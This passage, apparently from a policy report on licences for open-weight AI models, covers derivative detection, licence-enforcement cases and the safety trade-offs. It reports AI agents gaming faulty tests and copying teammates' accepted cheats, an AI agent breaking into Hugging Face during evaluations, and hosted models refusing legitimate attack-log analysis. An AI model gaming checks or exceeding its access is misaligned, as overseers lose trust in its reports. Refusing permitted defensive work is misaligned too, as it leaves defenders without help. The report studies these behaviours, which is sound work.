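A steward that searches a whole platform needs a very low rate of false alarms. For example, a platform might host one million models, of which 1,000 are undeclared derivatives of the network's model. A detector that finds 95% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models would flag 950 derivatives and 9,990 models that are not derivatives.

- It correctly flags 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 models.
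- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 models.

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. If the steward wrote to every flagged publisher, more than nine in ten letters would go to publishers who had not breached the licence. At an hour per flag, one person working full time would need more than five years to check them all by hand.

A second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, would leave about 900 true flags and 100 false ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But two tests based on the configuration file would tend to make the same mistakes, since many unrelated models use the same design. The second test should compare the weights or use planted prompts instead.

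### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In the best-known recent cases, outsiders found the origin of a model without statistical analysis. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic and found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

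Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one extra clause, quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Commercial products, including those built on derivative works, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in their interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor had announced annualised revenue above $1 billion in November 2025, or more than $80 million a month, which is well over the revenue threshold.

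Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning Kimi at the start had been a mistake. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. That share would not matter under the clause, which sets no minimum. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dated the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

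It is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The terms of that partnership may have replaced the clause. An outsider who discovers where a model came from may still not know which private agreements apply.

Moonshot's later terms, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a July 2026 post (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), are stricter. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of Kimi K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a display clause because the developer deals with its largest users before they launch.

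The model's origin also became a political problem for Cursor. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Displaying a model's name takes almost no programming, but a company may have other reasons to keep the name quiet.

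### Rakuten and DeepSeek V3

The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 under Apache 2.0 on 17 March 2026 (Rakuten, 2026). The description on its model card credits "the best from the open-source community" but does not name DeepSeek. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that developers soon found that the configuration file named DeepSeek V3 and listed the same number of layers and layer width as DeepSeek's model. Both models also have 671 billion weights in total.

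A shared design does not prove that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also uses DeepSeek's design, but Moonshot trained it from scratch. Rakuten's model is exactly the same size as DeepSeek's, which makes it much more likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. Because Rakuten published its weights, anyone with enough computing power can compare the two models directly.

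Rakuten's obligations to DeepSeek depend on which version of V3 it used. DeepSeek first released V3 under a custom licence (linked from ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*) with use restrictions that distributors must pass on. In March 2025, it released an improved V3 under the MIT licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). If Rakuten used the improved version, it could release a model based on it under Apache 2.0 as long as it kept DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text. If it used the first version, it also had to pass on the use restrictions, which Apache 2.0 does not contain.

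KOCPC reports that Rakuten had removed the MIT licence and added a notice file as the controversy grew. If so, public criticism led to the change within days, while a lawsuit might have taken years. But Cursor and Rakuten had both left the original model's name where others could find it. A company that changed the name might have escaped detection, so these cases provide little evidence of how many others have hidden a model's origin.

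### Turning a match into a claim

Once the steward has shown that a model descends from the licensed one, it needs a legal right it can enforce. This might be copyright in the weights, if copyright covers them, or a contract with the publisher. The steward must also prove what it owns. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Germany in 2015 for breaking the GPL. He lost in 2016 and again on appeal in 2019, largely because he had not shown clearly enough which code was his and how VMware had used it.

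A model steward could face the same difficulty if many people contributed to its official release. It should keep a dated copy of every release, record who trained each version on what, and have contributors agree in writing that it may enforce the licence for them. It should also keep a list of everyone with a separate licence, so that it doesn't accuse its own customers of a breach.

### What GPL enforcement has achieved

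Copyright holders of GPL software have mostly used legal threats to get source code released, and have seldom won much money. In 2003, after complaints about its Linksys home routers, Cisco released the source code for the GPL software in them. Volunteers used the code to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that now runs on many brands of router. In 2004 a Munich court barred Sitecom from distributing GPL networking software unless it followed the licence. In the United States, developers of BusyBox, a set of tools common in small devices, sued 14 companies in 2009, including the retailer Best Buy. Most such cases ended in settlements.

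Damages can be substantial when a case reaches judgment. *Permissive-Washing* cites *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a Paris appeals court ordered the telephone company Orange to pay a small software firm more than half a million euros for violating the GPL. The litigation had lasted over a decade, and a model licensed today might be obsolete long before such a case ended.

The versions of the GPL differ in how they treat someone who breaks the terms and then complies. Under version 2, the violator's rights end automatically, and the licence has no terms for restoring them. On a strict reading, a company that had shipped Linux without source code would need forgiveness from every one of its thousands of copyright owners.

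Version 3 also ends the rights automatically but provides two ways to restore them:

1. **The company stops by itself.** Suppose it comes into compliance on 1 May. Its rights return provisionally that day. They become permanent if the copyright owner does not notify it of the violation within 60 days.
2. **The owner complains first.** If the company has never had a notice from that owner before and corrects the violation within 30 days of receiving one, its rights return permanently.

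Under version 3 of the GPL, a licensee who receives a second notice from the same copyright owner does not automatically get another 30 days to fix the breach. In 2017 many Linux developers promised to apply the version 3 rules to their version 2 code, partly because one contributor had been pursuing companies for money over minor breaches.

These rules suit some breaches of a model licence better than others. If a distributor forgot to name the parent model, adding the name within 30 days repairs nearly all the harm. If it used the network's name for a model that fails the behaviour test, it can rename the model, but programs that have already downloaded it may keep running it. If the licence bans such models altogether, taking the file down does not remove copies already downloaded. A drafter could allow 30 days to supply missing records and require immediate suspension for a failed test.

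### Asking a platform to remove a model

A hosting platform can act much faster than a court. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the message board 4chan and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that made it easy to try. The company then changed course and blocked access completely (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*).

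GPT-J's Apache licence does not forbid such a model, so Hugging Face was acting on its own judgement rather than enforcing a licence. It had no content policy for a case like this at the time. A platform can therefore remove a model without settling whether anyone owns the weights, but people who had already downloaded this one kept their copies.

A steward could also use the formal takedown procedure in US copyright law. The steward sends the platform a notice of infringement, and the platform can avoid liability by promptly removing the model. If the uploader objects, the platform restores the model after 10 to 14 business days unless the steward sues. But the notice has to allege copyright infringement, which is a doubtful claim for weights. A steward that knowingly misrepresented its rights could owe the uploader damages.

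It would be better for platforms to promise, in their own terms of service, to act on breaches of a model's licence. They could first label the model as disputed and give the uploader time to respond, and remove it only in clear cases. That would take staff and money. Gorwa and Veale describe platforms' existing moderation through licences as "creative but potentially unsustainable", and a platform that received 9,990 mistaken complaints would soon stop reviewing them.

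### People whom enforcement rarely reaches

A company that runs a modified model only for its own staff has no duties under the illustrative licence, and outsiders couldn't detect such use anyway. Outsiders can see only the answers from a hosted service, so to detect a breach the steward has to rely on planted prompts, mistakes like Cursor's or disclosures by employees.

Anonymous publishers can return under a new name after each removal, or share files directly between users so that no platform has control. US law lets a copyright owner demand an uploader's identity from a platform, but only for a copyright claim. The uploader may also have given the platform a false name.

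Even if the steward knows who a foreign publisher is, stopping them may be hard. A California judgment does not by itself bind anyone in China, so the steward may have to start again in a Chinese court, where the weights may have a different legal status. Governments have further protection. If the US federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can claim money in a special court but can't get an order to stop the use. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits, with exceptions mostly for commercial activity.

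### When evasion costs less than compliance

For everyone else, the decision depends partly on cost. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *H* the cost of hiding, *p* the chance that enforcement succeeds and *L* the loss if it does. A company that cares only about money will evade the licence if

H + p × L < C.

Suppose complying with the licence would cost a company $50,000 a year in testing and delays, while hiding the model's origin would cost $5,000. If the steward enforced the licence successfully, the company would pay $400,000 in legal fees, damages and the cost of replacing the model. The steward has a 30% chance of finding the model, then a 50% chance of proving its origin, then a 50% chance of winning, so the overall chance of enforcement is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The expected cost of evasion is therefore $5,000 + 0.075 × $400,000 = $35,000, which is $15,000 less than the cost of complying.

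| Situation | Cost of complying | Expected cost of evading | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $50,000 | $35,000 | Evade |
| Steward finds 80% of hidden models | $50,000 | $85,000 | Comply |
| Steward pays $30,000 of the testing cost | $20,000 | $35,000 | Comply |
| Licence requires only a notice, costing $500 | $500 | $35,000 | Comply |
| First breach forgiven if corrected within 30 days | $50,000 | $12,500 | Evade |

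In the last row, the company waits for a complaint. The steward has a 15% chance of finding the model and proving its origin, and if it does, the company pays the $50,000 it would have paid anyway. A generous cure rule therefore protects careless people but also makes it cheaper to cheat once. The licence could limit forgiveness to honest mistakes, or require a company that complies late to pay for testing every version it had already released.

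The invented figures leave out reputation, which can matter more to a well-known company than damages. For an anonymous hobbyist with no reputation or assets at stake, *L* is close to zero, and even a cheap test may be more trouble than ignoring the licence.

### Rebuilding the work: the chardet dispute

A person can also avoid a licence by rebuilding the licensed work instead of copying it. Hatta argues that copyleft always depended on rewriting being expensive. A company that wanted the functions of a large GPL program could either comply with the licence or pay skilled programmers for years of work. AI coding tools have made rewriting much cheaper, starting with small libraries.

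The best-known example is the dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim wrote it and released it under the LGPL, and Dan Blanchard later maintained it for many years. According to chardet's release notes, version 7.0.0 came out on 2 March 2026 as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" with the same name and interface. Blanchard produced it with Anthropic's AI model Claude in roughly five working days.

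Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) sets out the arguments. In a traditional "clean room" rewrite, the programmers have never seen the original code, so they can't copy it even by accident. Blanchard knew the old code well, and Pilgrim said using a code generator did not change this. Blanchard answered that a clean room is only one way to make an independent work. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. According to a comparison tool, the new code had less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions.

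The low overlap does not settle whether the new code is a derived work. As Corbet points out, a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would look very different from the original, yet most people would call it one. Claude had also opened some of the old source code and had almost certainly seen chardet during training. Blanchard acknowledged that Claude "already knows chardet" and published transcripts of each time it accessed the old code.

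On the other side, Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said later in March that he saw no basis for requiring the new version of the program to use the LGPL. He noted that nobody had identified any protected expression from the old version that survived in the new one (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is the stronger position unless someone finds such a passage, because copyright does not protect what a program does. Hatta reports that the dispute had not reached court by the middle of 2026.

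Corbet observes that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had published the rewrite as a new library under another name. A compatibility licence could similarly stop someone from releasing a rebuilt model under the original name, even where the licence doesn't cover the weights.

### Proving distillation

For models, the closest equivalent to rewriting is distillation. Generating the training data can be cheap. One million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, which would cost $15,000 at the price Willison lists for output from Kimi K3, $15 per million tokens. The developer still has to train the new model, but can avoid most of the cost of building one if they already have a suitable model to start from.

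Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, and the new model's behaviour gives only weak clues. A model may give another model's name as its own, but it could have learned the name from AI-generated conversations, which are common on the web. Two models may make the same unusual mistakes because one was trained on the other's outputs or because both were trained on the same public dataset.

A host that keeps records has better evidence. It may see one customer send a million varied questions in a week and link the account to a company that soon releases a similar model. This does not help with an open-weight model, because anyone can generate the answers on their own computer, where the steward has no records.

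McDuff and colleagues suggest watermarking, which gives a model's text a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. A model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the pattern. But the software that runs a model usually adds the watermark as it chooses each word, so someone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off. A developer could train the pattern into the weights instead, although further fine-tuning may weaken it.

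A court could order a developer to hand over its training records, which would be far better evidence than any statistical test. But the steward would first need enough evidence to bring a case, and a right to enforce the licence against a developer who may never have accepted it.

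## Weighing the safety gains against the costs

A steward would catch only some breaches, so a compatibility licence would rely mostly on people following it willingly. Its effect on safety depends on how much harm those people would otherwise have caused, and on how much the tests and records burden people who were doing no harm.

### What could improve

Suppose a popular open-weight model carries the illustrative licence, and most people who modify it comply.

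Safeguards and documentation would then be more likely to stay with each copy. Chae and colleagues describe how safety information becomes detached from a model as people modify and re-release it, and *Don't Trust the Label* reports that 65% of Hugging Face models have no recognisable licence tag. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, which a developer required to run the behaviour test could discover before release. But the gain depends on the quality of the test. Chae and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which an organisation satisfies a formal measure without making anything safer. Developers often warn in model cards that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests.

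The network could also trace and fix flaws more quickly. If someone found that the original model leaked private text from its training data, the steward could use the records of parent models to warn everyone who had published a descendant. Anyone running a descendant would still have to install the correction. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as a benefit of open-weight models that providers can't change them once they are in use, but this also lets users ignore a fix.

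If both the parent and the modified model were available, outside researchers could check whether the published description of a change was accurate and look for side effects. But Hugging Face hosts far too many models for researchers to examine them all, so they would probably check the popular ones and few of the others.

The licence would also hold responsible firms and their rivals to the same minimum standard. A company may want to spend two weeks testing each release but fear that a rival will use that time to win its customers. If both build on the licensed model, the licence requires both to test. This works only if the rival has no comparable model with easier terms. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common scale of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American one,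 Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Closed models had taken 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's. If Kimi carried a demanding licence and Ergo did not, a company could switch to Ergo and give up about three months of progress.

### When copyleft forces publication

Ordinary copyleft can make a dangerous modification public. Suppose a security company fine-tunes an AGPL-licensed model to break into computer systems and lets 20 vetted customers use it online. The AGPL requires the company to offer them the source. If the weights count as source, any of the 20 may lawfully download and publish them. The GPL has the same effect once the company gives a customer a copy. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) warns that strong copyleft may oblige developers to share more than they want to or lawfully can.

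The company could keep the model to itself, but then its customers couldn't use it to find their own weaknesses. Vendrov and Kozak propose a duty to publish, but they would also have developers check a model before release, for example by showing it to a safety researcher. They do not say whether the developer must still publish if the researcher objects.

The illustrative licence avoids part of the problem because a host never has to hand over weights. But anyone who receives a copy may publish it, so the licence needs an exception that lets developers share dangerous versions in confidence, like the one for models trained on patient records. The exception would hide from the public the modifications that most need inspection, so the developer should have to show them to an independent reviewer. Forced publication is a strong reason not to use the GPL or AGPL as a safety measure, but a much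 weaker reason not to use a licence written for safety that includes this exception.

### People who would ignore the licence

A safety condition restrains people who obey licences more than people who intend harm. Vendrov and Kozak concede that lawsuits would not deter state actors, and a criminal willing to break into a hospital's computers won't worry about breaching a licence. As AISI notes, people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model once its developer has released it.

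Suppose that 100 modified versions of a model have weak safeguards, 80 through carelessness and 20 on purpose. If the licence leads developers to repair 60 of those 80, 40 weak versions remain. That helps a school that might have picked one of the repaired versions for its pupils, but it does not stop someone who wants help with a crime, because that person needs only one of the 20 that were weakened on purpose.

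Not everyone who misuses a model is determined or skilled, however. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, presents a mathematical model of release decisions that separates sophisticated adversaries, who can strip safeguards or find another model, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. Removable safeguards can still deter opportunists. If a release with safeguards and one without are otherwise equal, the safeguards are worth having when

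δ × m > f × v.

Here *m* is the harm that opportunists would do without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards prevent. The value of defenders' protective work with the model is *v*, and *f* is the share of that value lost because the safeguards get in the way. If m = 100, δ = 60%, v = 200 and f = 13%, the safeguards prevent 60 units of harm and reduce the value of defenders' work by 26. If *f* rose above 30%, the lost value would exceed the harm prevented.

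The original model's safeguards already deter opportunists who download it, so a licence adds to δ only if it makes ready-made versions without safeguards harder to find. A renaming rule doesn't do that, because such a version can stay online under its new name. A ban might, if the large platforms enforced it, but it would also raise *f*.

If a ban kept models that will analyse attack code out of circulation, defenders would lose a tool, while attackers could ignore the ban. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal security evaluations. Hugging Face tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions, but according to Commey, the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Nobody has measured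 how often such refusals happen.

A licence also cannot preserve safeguards that the original model never had. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or from attacking a simulated network. If a licence used K3 as its reference model, descendants that did the same would count as equally safe.

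### The steward as a target

If many companies install whatever the steward publishes, someone who broke into the steward's systems could put a hidden flaw into all their models at once. A government could also press the steward to add a political test or cut off foreign users. Commey lists similar dangers for companies that control hosted models, including political capture and failures that affect every customer at once.

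The danger is smaller if the steward can't change a model without its user's consent. Under the illustrative licence, the steward can publish a correction but can't install it, and a board must approve new tests. Users could wait for independent checks before installing a correction, but the known flaw would remain until they did. A steward with remote control would also lose some users. Commey describes a June 2026 US national-security memorandum that requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing the systems the agencies use for their missions.

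### The same fix and the same flaw

Compatible copies can receive the same correction, but they are also likely to share flaws. Suppose ten hospitals each use a model, and each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. The table compares ten copies that share every fault with ten models whose faults are independent.

| | Shared faults | Independent faults |
|---|---|---|
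| Average number of hospitals with a fault | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one hospital has a fault | 5% | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% |
| Chance that five or more have a fault | 5% | About 0.006% |

When faults are independent, at least one of the ten hospitals has trouble in four years out of ten, but a widespread failure almost never happens. Shared faults leave most years free of trouble, but about once in 20 years they make all ten hospitals fail together.

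Sharing also speeds up repairs. If the network fixes a fault in 10 days, while separate developers need 100 days each, the hospitals together average 0.5 × 10 = 5 faulty days a year with the shared model and 0.5 × 100 = 50 with separate ones. The shared model is then better unless a day of simultaneous failure is more than ten times as bad, per hospital, as a day of isolated failure. Simultaneous failure could be that bad if it left patients with no other hospital to go to.

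Real models fall between these extremes. Copies of one model share many flaws whether or not a licence requires compatibility, because they share most of their weights. Separately developed models can also behave alike. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer-treatment decisions. GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus, which come from different companies, had a concordance of 0.80 in their verdicts, the same as GLM-5.1 and GLM-5. Such agreement does not prove that the models share faults, since two models also agree when both are right.

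A compatibility licence would add some uniformity of its own, because every developer would prepare for the same behaviour test. If the test had no questions about insulin doses, they might all overlook the same fault. The steward could reduce this risk by commissioning test items from several independent groups and letting developers build their safeguards in different ways.

### Cheating among connected agents

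Flaws can also spread between models that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem for which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer, so honest code failed that test. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete.

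Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the record still cheated.

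Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

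Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These differences suggest that a network of different models might resist the spread better than one of identical copies, but Vaid did not test mixed networks.

The experiments are relevant to any system in which agents build on shared work, because only the information the agents were given changed, not their weights. They do not test licences, because nobody modified a model or passed one on, and the rule against cheating was in the agents' instructions, not in any licence terms. The evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways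 to cheat.

In one of Vaid's experiments, only 2 of 314 agents (0.6%) cheated in teams whose shared record was empty. A model with that failure rate would easily pass a behaviour test that allowed 2%, yet the same model cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. The test should therefore include items in which the model sees other agents break a rule and get away with it. In another experiment, 33% cheated before there was any earlier work to copy, which Vaid traced to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

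### Other ways to reduce the same harm

A licence is one of several measures that a developer or government could choose, and they can use more than one.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Can anyone reverse it? | Who decides | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility licence | People who accept the terms or fear a lawsuit | The steward can withdraw the name, but copies remain | The developer and the steward | Tests, records and renaming |
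| Hosted access | Every customer, but not people who find a substitute | Yes; the provider can add safeguards or close accounts | The provider | Fees, less privacy and refusals of legitimate work |
| Staged release | Everyone outside the first group, until the release date | The developer can postpone release but can't undo it | The developer | Waiting |
| Platform rules | People who use that platform | The platform can remove or restore a model, but downloaded copies remain | The platform | Mistaken removals and extra steps |
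| Binding law | People and companies that the state can reach | Lawmakers can amend the law, but copies remain | Legislators, regulators and courts | Compliance costs and perhaps fewer models |

Hosted access gives a developer the most control, but people can get around that control. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy from Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. Hosting can also delay defenders longer than attackers. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed figures, sophisticated attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders need about 17 months.

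Staged release works only if defenders use the time. Commey gives the chance that a selected defender deploys protection before an attacker finds a substitute, and before public release, as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ)),

where μ is how many times a year defenders would deploy protection on average, λ is the same rate for attackers finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The baseline has μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. A head start of 264 days would succeed about 66% of the time, and one of 11 days about 7%.

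Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent hosting in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and with a wider range of assumptions the first policy barely beat permanent hosting. A compatibility licence belongs to the first policy because it is meant to stop a release with safeguards from turning into one without them.

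Platform rules can reach people who never read a licence. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, let them report misuse in a standard form, and delist models with a record of misuse.

Laws can bind people who never agreed to any terms, but many target the largest developers. Chae and colleagues note that the EU and California rules on disclosing safety risks mainly cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. The seven-billion-weight model in the earlier retraining example needs 8.4 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the lower threshold. A licence could cover small models like this one. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that an Illinois law taking effect in January 2027 requires large developers to protect their weights from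 theft. That requirement does not help with weights that a developer gives away.

Lawmakers can also misjudge how open development works. Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety proposals often assume one company controls a product's distribution and everything that happens afterwards. A compatibility licence instead gives small developers duties suited to what they control, which is their own changes.

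### Who would have to adopt it

A licence can bind others only if a developer chooses it, and many of the most important developers are in China. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their most capable models private, while Chinese leaders promote open release. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

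Leading open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones to matter for safety. The UK AISI found in July 2026 that they matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a lag that was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and CAISI still found a large gap for Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

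An American steward could therefore write an excellent licence that few widely used models carry. Governments have been reluctant to fill the gap. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in 2025, but other officials blocked them. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the government's voluntary safety review.

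Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring all models, wherever they come from, to pass safety tests for access to the US market. Such a rule could bind American companies that host or sell a Chinese model even if its developer had chosen the MIT licence. It would not cover people who download the weights for themselves. A steward's test could still be useful, because a regulator could accept its results instead of designing a separate test for every small modification.

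### Where a licence could change the outcome

A licence is most likely to work with developers who would repair a broken safeguard if they knew about it. These include start-ups, hospitals, hobbyists who publish fine-tuned models, and companies that host models for others. A licence is suited to reducing harms that grow with the number of faulty copies in use, such as bad medical advice or leaks of private data. If all faulty copies are used equally, a licence that removes 60% of them prevents about 60% of that harm.

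The licence could reduce opportunistic misuse, such as writing fraudulent messages, if the main sites don't offer versions of the model without safeguards, because people who can't remove the safeguards themselves may give up. It would have little effect if even one popular site offered such a version.

A licence would hardly change what states and organised criminals do, and it is a poor defence against disasters that someone could cause with a single copy of a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example of how capable open models already are. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. If a model could give decisive help with a biological weapon, its developer would have to prevent that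 before publishing the weights, or not publish them.
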